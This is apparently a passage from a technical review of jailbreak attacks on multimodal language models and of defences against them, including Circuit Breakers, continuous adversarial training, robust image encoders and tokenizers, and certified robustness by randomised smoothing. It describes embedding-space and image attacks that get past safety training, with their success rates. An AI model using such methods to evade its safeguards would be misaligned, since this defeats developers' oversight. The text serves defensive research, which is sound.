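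Some of the defended model's replies were gibberish. Automatic judges sometimes mistook these for harmful answers, so Rando and colleagues did not count replies with many special characters as successes. About 34% of the replies to mixture images and 53% of the replies to text attacks were neither refusals nor successes, compared with about 15% and 14% before the defence. This increase is roughly what Circuit Breakers should produce, because the method diverts harmful output without necessarily replacing it with a refusal. But a badly damaged model would also resist attacks, and they report no test of how well the defended Chameleon answered ordinary questions.

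### A stronger search against the same defence

The low success rate for optimised embeddings on Mistral was surprising, because freely chosen vectors had worked for nearly every request on other models. Schwinn and Geisler repeated the test on the two defended text models that Zou and colleagues had released, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024). A few changes to the search raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. When they also generated several replies during each attack and counted an attack as successful if any reply was harmful, the rate was 100% on both models.

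That last step gave the attack more chances, so the jump to 100% is partly due to more generous counting. It is still a reasonable way to test whether V contains any point that the search can reach. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 of the apparent successes by hand and found one mistake, but other replies to that request were harmful anyway. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without the defence, so the result shows that V was still there but not how much harder Circuit Breakers made the search.

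Schwinn and Geisler say that an attack that can use any embedding is unrealistically strong against a proprietary system, because users can't insert vectors into it. Such an attack matters mostly for open models. They also mention early reports by others that hand-written prompts got past the defence, which would be a more practical problem.

Their result removes much of the reason for reading attack success rates of 0% or 3.8% as evidence of a closed region. Similarly low rates on Mistral and Llama-3 had come from a weak search, and the search on Chameleon used an objective that the defence was well placed to resist. If the defence mainly made such searches harder, it would have stopped both image and text attacks, whether or not they shared a region. Their result doesn't show that better images would succeed on the defended Chameleon, however, because they attacked text-only models and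 an image can produce only some of the vectors they were free to choose.

### Training on shifted embeddings

Adversarial training works more directly. Developers attack the model during training and adjust its weights until it responds properly to the attacked inputs. This is slow with text attacks because every training example needs a search over tokens. Continuous adversarial training avoids the search by shifting the embeddings of a harmful request, using the gradient. In the version that Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied, each step finds the shift δ that most favours the harmful reply, while moving each token's vector by at most a distance ε. It then changes the weights to reduce

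−α · log [ p(safe reply | e + δ) / p(harmful reply | e + δ) ] − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The symbol e stands for the request's original embeddings, and α sets the balance between safety and usefulness. Without the second part, the model could lower the loss by refusing every request.

The shifted vectors generally match no token, so the model trains on points that are close to real text but that no text can produce. Fu and Wang then attacked six trained models with ordinary text. The table shows their results for the GCG and PAIR attacks. It also shows each model's usefulness, measured as the share of its answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

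| Model | GCG success, before and after | PAIR success, before and after | Answers preferred, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
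| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

This is better evidence for a shared region than the Chameleon test, because the training changes the response to particular input embeddings and the attacks that stop working are of another kind. The parts of V between tokens seem to be continuous with the parts that contain text. The evidence is weaker for some models, because their answers also got worse. Mistral's declined so much that its resistance may partly reflect a general loss of ability. On Qwen2.5, though, GCG lost more than two thirds of its success while the answers stayed fairly good.

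Fu and Wang also offer a proof of why training on embeddings helps against attacks on the input, for a much simpler model that solves regression problems with linear attention. Up to constants, they bound its error under attack by

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The attacker changes M of the N examples in the input, each by at most ρ. The values σ₁, …, σ_d are the factors by which the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε during training makes the bound smaller. For example, if every σ is 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the bound. However, the σ values come from the trained matrix, so they could also change with ε. The proof doesn't address refusals, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish it for a chat model.

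Fu and Wang added a penalty to keep the σ values close together, as the bound suggests. On Vicuna, the share of preferred answers rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, though resistance to attacks fell slightly. On Llama-3.1, the share of preferred answers fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, so the penalty does not help every model.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how training combines the losses from different requests. A plain average can hide a few requests on which the attack still works. They replaced it with an objective whose main part is

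τ · log( average of exp(Lᵢ/τ) )

where Lᵢ is the loss on request i. If four requests have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the average is 1. With τ = 10 the new value is about 1.16, and with τ = 1 it is 2.67, almost all of it due to the one bad request. Training then concentrates on that request.

This helped most where the original method had left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate of four kinds of text attack fell from 44.1% to 20.6% for one such method. On Zephyr-7B, with MixAT as the starting point, it fell from 1.25% to zero, a difference of two successes in 160 attempts (40 requests for each attack). MixAT is a 2025 method that trains on text attacks as well as shifted embeddings. The change went too far in one version of Llama-3, which resisted every attack but scored only 65% on a test of simple harmless requests.

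Both 2026 studies tested their models only with text, so they show only that training near T, the embeddings text can reach, protects points in T. Whether it also protects against freely chosen vectors, or images whose vectors lie far from any token, is untested. Schwinn and Geisler's experience with Circuit Breakers is a reason to expect that some of these vectors would still succeed as attacks.

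### Training the image encoder

For images, developers can leave the language model alone and train the encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this without labels or captions. Let f be the encoder under training and f_old the original. For each training image x, an attack looks for the altered image z, with no pixel value changed by more than ε, that makes

|f(z) − f_old(x)|²

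as large as possible. Training then adjusts f to make this worst case small. The new encoder should give the altered picture nearly the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. Since the embeddings of clean images should also change little, the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without any retraining of the projection or the language model.

Earlier work trained CLIP to classify attacked photographs using ImageNet's labels. This distorted the embeddings of things outside those labels and made LLaVA's captions worse. *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, a 2025 follow-up, again uses text to guide the training but aims to use higher-quality text.

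The next table shows LLaVA-1.5's average score on two image captioning tests and two visual question-answering tests. Pixel changes are fractions of the full range, so 4/255 means that each pixel value changes by at most four levels.

| Image encoder | No attack | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
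| Trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

In a separate test, the attack had to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as one giving false financial advice. It succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the encoder trained at 4/255.

The language model's weights stayed the same, so V can't have changed. Training the encoder reduced how far it stretches small pixel changes, which changed the embeddings an attacker could reach from a photograph by small steps. By contrast, Circuit Breakers and adversarial training of the language model try to change V itself.

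### Training an image tokenizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues applied the same idea to discrete image tokenizers in February 2026. A codebook can absorb some small changes, but it gave little protection. The classifier built on one tokenizer, UniTok, averaged 84.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attacks of both 2/255 and 4/255. FuseLIP, which uses the tokenizer TiTok, fell from 77.3% to 4.0% at 2/255 and 0.6% at 4/255. A language model that receives images through UniTok answered 66.9% of questions correctly on clean images, but only 10.0% and 6.4% at the two attack sizes.

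The researchers trained only the tokenizer's encoder, for one pass through ImageNet, and left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. The attack used in training pushed the encoder's vectors, taken before the codebook lookup, away from their original values. The main tests used stronger attacks, which targeted the whole system's answer and relied on an approximate gradient to get past the codebook. Each cell below gives percent accuracy with no attack, then under attack at 2/255 and 4/255.

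| Size of changes in training | UniTok, classification | FuseLIP, classification and retrieval | Language model with UniTok, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 84.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 77.3 / 4.0 / 0.6 | 66.9 / 10.0 / 6.4 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 / 60.3 / 36.0 | 74.6 / 52.1 / 27.0 | 62.5 / 45.2 / 35.2 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 / 65.1 / 50.1 | 72.2 / 55.2 / 38.3 | 59.1 / 47.1 / 39.4 |
| 12/255 | 72.8 / 61.8 / 51.5 | 68.1 / 55.3 / 40.0 | 57.5 / 47.0 / 40.0 |
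| 16/255 | 66.7 / 58.7 / 49.3 | 63.5 / 52.6 / 40.6 | 54.6 / 45.6 / 38.6 |

These are large gains from changing one component. Training at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 to 4.4 points, and training at 16/255 lowered it by 12 to 17. Going beyond 8/255 lowered clean accuracy further for little additional gain, and for UniTok the largest setting was worse than 12/255 in every column.

The study also found that training against one attack gave partial protection against another. On ImageNet, the UniTok classifier trained at 8/255 kept 61.5% accuracy at 4/255 under the kind of attack used in training, but only 23.6% under the attack on the whole system. Both attacks had reduced the original classifier's accuracy to zero. Testing only with the training attack would therefore have greatly overestimated the trained classifier's robustness. Even the lower figure was measured under one particular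 attack and doesn't guarantee the same accuracy under others.

Training the whole system with labels gave better results on the task used for training but much worse results on other tasks. With TiTok, it reached 79.4% accuracy against perturbations of up to 2/255 on a set of ten easy image classes, compared with 64.4% for the label-free method. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues put the label-trained tokenizer back into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on two retrieval tasks fell to 31.8% and 15.2%, compared with about 60% on both for the label-free version.

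The number of changed codes was a poor measure of damage. At 4/255, attacks that failed to change FuseLIP's answer still changed about 125 of the 128 codes in an image. Loughzali and colleagues similarly found that replacing nearly every code in medical images with a neighbouring code did little harm.

All these tests measured wrong answers. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also show a few images that led the original system to produce harmful captions but that the trained system described correctly, though they don't measure refusals. They didn't train Chameleon's tokenizer, so the effect of such training on Rando and colleagues' images is unknown.

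### Small changes and unrestricted images

A limit of 4/255 makes sense when an attacker wants to alter someone else's photograph without anyone noticing. But a user who wants a model to comply with a harmful request doesn't need to hide the change. Rando and colleagues, for example, let their search distort the images as much as necessary.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, when V is a disc of radius 0.4, the image's embedding has to move about 1.18 to enter it. Suppose training has made the encoder less sensitive, so that a change of 4/255 to the image moves the embedding by at most 0.1, which is too little to reach V. Training has not made V any smaller, and if the embedding keeps moving at that rate, a change of about 47/255 could still reach it. The attacker could also start from a different picture, including one unlike any photograph in the training data, for which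 training may not have reduced the encoder's sensitivity at all.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested larger changes on LLaVA with 40 harmful requests. Their trained encoder had seen changes of up to 4/255.

| Largest pixel change | Harmful outputs, original encoder | Harmful outputs, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
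| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The protection held well beyond the perturbation size used in training, further than the example suggests. At 64/255 it had clearly begun to fail, and the model produced ten more harmful outputs than it did without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, because better attacks might produce more harmful outputs at every perturbation size.

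The tokenizers lost accuracy at smaller perturbations. Under the milder attack used in training, the UniTok classifier trained at 4/255 had an ImageNet accuracy of 62.5% at 4/255, 17.7% at 8/255 and 0.8% at 16/255. Training at 16/255 raised accuracy at 16/255 to 19.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 42.3%, from 67.3% for the original. An unrestricted attack can change a pixel value by up to 255 levels, about sixteen times the largest change in any of these training runs.

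## What can be proved about the worst case

A failed attack rules out only the inputs it tried. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated size can alter a model's output, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. It usually proves that the output stays the same for every altered image x + δ with |δ| < R, where R is the certified radius and |δ| is the total length of the change, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A certificate for a refusal would prove that no image within R of x produces embeddings in V, the set that leads to the unwanted output.

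### Limiting how far an embedding can move

A function f has the Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · |x′ − x|

holds for every pair of inputs. Changing an image by a length ε then moves its embedding by at most Lε. If the embedding starts at a distance D from V, no change shorter than D/L can take it there. In the two-dimensional example, D was 1.18 when V had a radius of 0.4. With L = 2, the image would be safe from every change shorter than 0.59.

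For a real model, nobody knows either number. Calculating D requires a map of V, which doesn't exist. L is hard to compute, and simply multiplying the layers' largest stretches gives far too high a value. Suppose one layer triples horizontal distances and divides vertical ones by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every length unchanged, so L is 1, but the product is 9. If the method overestimated by a factor of two at each of 24 layers, the result would be about 17 million times too large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe such bounds as very loose for expressive networks. A bound on the stretch near one image would be more useful, but they call it intractable to compute for general networks.

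A codebook offers another way to use L, because a fused model's output can't change unless at least one image code changes. Let e₁ be the codebook entry nearest to the encoder's vector h, and e₂ any other entry. The distance from h to the boundary between their cells is

(|h − e₂|² − |h − e₁|²) / (2|e₂ − e₁|)

In the example with three codes, the image at (1.875, 1.625) is 0.12 from the nearest boundary. Any change to the image smaller than 0.12/L would therefore leave its code unchanged. A real image has many positions, and the one closest to a boundary sets the limit. This kind of proof would probably certify very little, because in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, even attacks that failed to change FuseLIP's answer changed nearly all of the image codes.

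### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier whose stability is easier to prove. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change shorter than

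R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32.

The proof uses the worst classifier that would still give these probabilities. With two possible answers, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The boundary must be 0.32 from the image for 10% of the noisy copies to fall beyond it. Moving the image by 0.32 puts it on the boundary, where each answer gets half of the copies. No other classifier that gives the wrong answer on 10% of the copies lets the attacker reach a tie with a shorter change. The formula is therefore the best possible given only these probabilities.

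Smoothing also solves the problem of finding L. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that changing the input by δ changes Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability by at most |δ|/σ. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/σ for any original network.

This makes the method usable on large networks, but the proof applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original remains as fragile as before. The probabilities are also estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

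The certified radii are small compared with the changes made by common attacks. Even a change of one level out of 255 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of about 1.52, almost five times the radius in the example. Certifying a radius of 1.52 with the same probabilities would take noise with σ ≈ 1.19, more than the whole range of a pixel value. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The classifier used for radius 3 was right on only 44% of unaltered images, because certifying the larger radius required more noise.

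### Certificates for image embeddings

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, applied the method to the embeddings of CLIP and two similar encoders. Their smoothed encoder f̂ returns the average embedding of the noisy copies. Let c be the average cosine similarity between those embeddings and the embedding f(x) of the clean image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For every altered image x′ within ε of x,

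cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as the right side is positive. With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.5 at ε ≈ 0.49 and to zero at ε ≈ 0.82.

Xia and colleagues report the radius within which the similarity provably stays above 0.5. They also trained an add-on that removes noise from the image before the encoder and corrects the embedding afterwards, without changing the encoder. The table gives their results for σ = 0.5, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

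| Encoder | Average radius without the add-on | Average radius with it | Images certified at 0.5, with it | Images certified at 0.75, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% | 0.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the radius comes from the add-on, presumably because ordinary encoders never learned to handle such noise. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a similar result for CLIP. Smoothing alone raised its average robustness at radius 0.5 from 4.0% to only 24.7%, and adding a denoiser raised it much further.

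Guaranteeing that an altered embedding keeps a similarity of 0.5 to the original gives weak protection against embedding matching. If the target embedding is at right angles to the original, another bound in the same paper allows the altered embedding a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 to the target. This limit would rule out the 0.96 that attackers reached on ImageBind, but it is well above 0.29, the average similarity there between natural photographs and their own labels.

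The guarantee is more useful when a later step depends only on which of several fixed embeddings is nearest to the image embedding. The smoothed SigLIP 2 provably kept the right class for 81.3% of images at radius 0.5 on a task with 50 ImageNet classes. When the task was to pick the right caption from a large collection, the figure was 7.1% with the same noise and 16.0% with half as much. Captions often resemble one another, so a small shift in the image embedding can change which one is nearest.

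A language model's reply does not depend on a nearest-neighbour rule like this, and Xia and colleagues do not certify generated text. They instead attacked two multimodal models that used smoothed encoders. When the attack they consider strongest could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on an image classification task was 87.2% with the defence and 3.8% without it. Doubling the limit reduced accuracy with the defence to 35.2%. These results are promising as a defence but prove nothing about the worst case. The 16/255 limit allows a change of length about 24 in a 224 × 224 image, nearly fifty times the best average radius in the table, and the tests used only eight noisy copies per image.

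Each image took 0.53 seconds with one copy, 0.89 with eight and 4.04 with 64. At that rate, the 10,000 copies used for the certificates would take about nine minutes per image.

### Certifying a verdict on the reply

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) certified whether a model's replies were harmless, which is closer to certifying a refusal. They gave LLaVA-1.6 a harmful request with many noisy copies of an image, and a second language model classified each reply as harmful or harmless. Because there are only two classes, the formula for classifiers applies directly. With noise of σ = 0.5, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 1.6 even if all 10,000 replies were classified as harmless.

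Certification with 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds on four data-centre GPUs. With 100 copies, it took 2.8 seconds and gave a radius about 60% as large. One of the example requests could not be certified because the model mostly complied with it.

This guarantee covers the whole system, including the generated replies, but it applies only to the judge's majority verdict. Near the edge of the radius, almost half of the replies could be harmful without changing that verdict. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed system also returns a verdict instead of the answer the original model would give. They propose another version that groups replies with the same meaning and returns one from the largest group. That would extend the guarantee to the meaning of the reply, but their experiments use the harmful-or-harmless verdict.

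They also allow for mistakes by the judge. If it is wrong with probability e and calls a share q of replies harmless, the true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944, so the mistakes make the certificate more cautious. But this assumes the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. A judge that passes 30% of harmful replies and never flags a harmless one would call 65% of replies harmless when half of them were harmful. The formula would then give a positive radius even though harmless replies were not in the majority.

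The guarantee does not cover an attacker who also changes the wording of the request, because only the image receives noise. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses guarantees against mixed kinds of change. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it is still difficult to certify how a model combines its inputs, generates text and follows instructions, and that current guarantees mostly do not cover attacks on its safety behaviour.

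### Images outside the certified neighbourhood

Each of these certificates covers a small ball around one image. The radii above are mostly below 1, whereas two 224 × 224 images of random noise are typically about 158 apart. Certifying every photograph in a large collection would therefore still leave almost all possible images uncovered.

As with adversarial training, this limitation matters most when a user doesn't need to disguise the picture and can submit any image, including one that already produces the unwanted output. Smoothing could even certify a large radius around such an image, because it guarantees only that the answer stays the same within that radius, whether or not the answer is acceptable.

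A proof about V needs an exact rule for which outputs are harmful, and a larger radius would not provide one. Each scoring rule used in the experiments gives a different V. A developer could prove that a model never prints one particular sentence, but a paraphrase might be just as harmful. The rule also has to exclude trivial solutions, such as a model that refuses everything, which has an empty V but is useless.

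### Why exhaustive search fails

A fused model has a finite number of possible image inputs, so testing could in principle cover all of them instead of only small neighbourhoods. Chameleon has far too many for this to be practical, with 2¹³³¹², or about 10⁴⁰⁰⁷, possible image sequences for each text request. A computer testing a billion billion sequences per second since the Big Bang would by now have covered every combination of codes in only nine of the 1,024 positions, with the others fixed. Some sequences may correspond to no image, which would make the set smaller, but nobody has a list of the ones that images can produce.

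Exact verification is meant to avoid this by checking whole sets of inputs at once. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that such methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. One image in Chameleon-7B produces 1,024 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 4.2 million activations, in a single layer. In 2025, Seferis and colleagues still described most formal methods as limited to models much smaller than those in use.

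### Theorems that predict adversarial examples

Other theorems show that adversarial examples must exist under certain assumptions. Their proofs use isoperimetric inequalities, which give the smallest possible size of the region within a given distance of a set. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point can be close to even a fairly small set.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a classifier that must tell two concentric spheres apart. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, which has radius 1 and lies in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

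Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises it only to 0.21. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. High dimension makes those errors easy to reach, but a classifier for these spheres can avoid them. A simpler network with unlimited training data learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for this problem, trained on a modest amount of data.

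Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over all possible images. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of its images.

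Real photographs are far from evenly spread. Suppose the images in a class used only the darker half of each pixel's range but were spread evenly within it. For a 224 × 224 colour image, U would be 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 129, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 85 levels out of 255. Photographs are much more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

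*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) replaces assumptions about data with assumptions about the network. Its theorem covers convolutional networks with random weights, so it doesn't apply to trained multimodal models.

The inequality behind the result for images can still say something about refusals. For a fixed request, let v be the share of all possible images that get the unwanted output. The share of images within ε of one of them is at least

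Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π) · ε)

If v is one in a million, at least 90% of all possible images are within a distance of 2.4 from a successful one. This holds with or without a codebook, because the inequality doesn't depend on how the model divides up the images. But almost all possible images look like random noise, so we can conclude little about photographs from this result.

A similar inequality holds for the noise used in smoothing, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies it to ordinary classifiers. If a model gives the unwanted output on 10% of noisy copies with σ = 0.25, at least half of the copies are within 0.32 of an image that produces that output. The certified radius in the earlier example is also 0.32, because a flat boundary is the extreme case in both proofs. Developers can estimate the share of failures among noisy copies of a particular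 image by sampling, but if the sample contains no failures, the true share could be zero or too small to detect.
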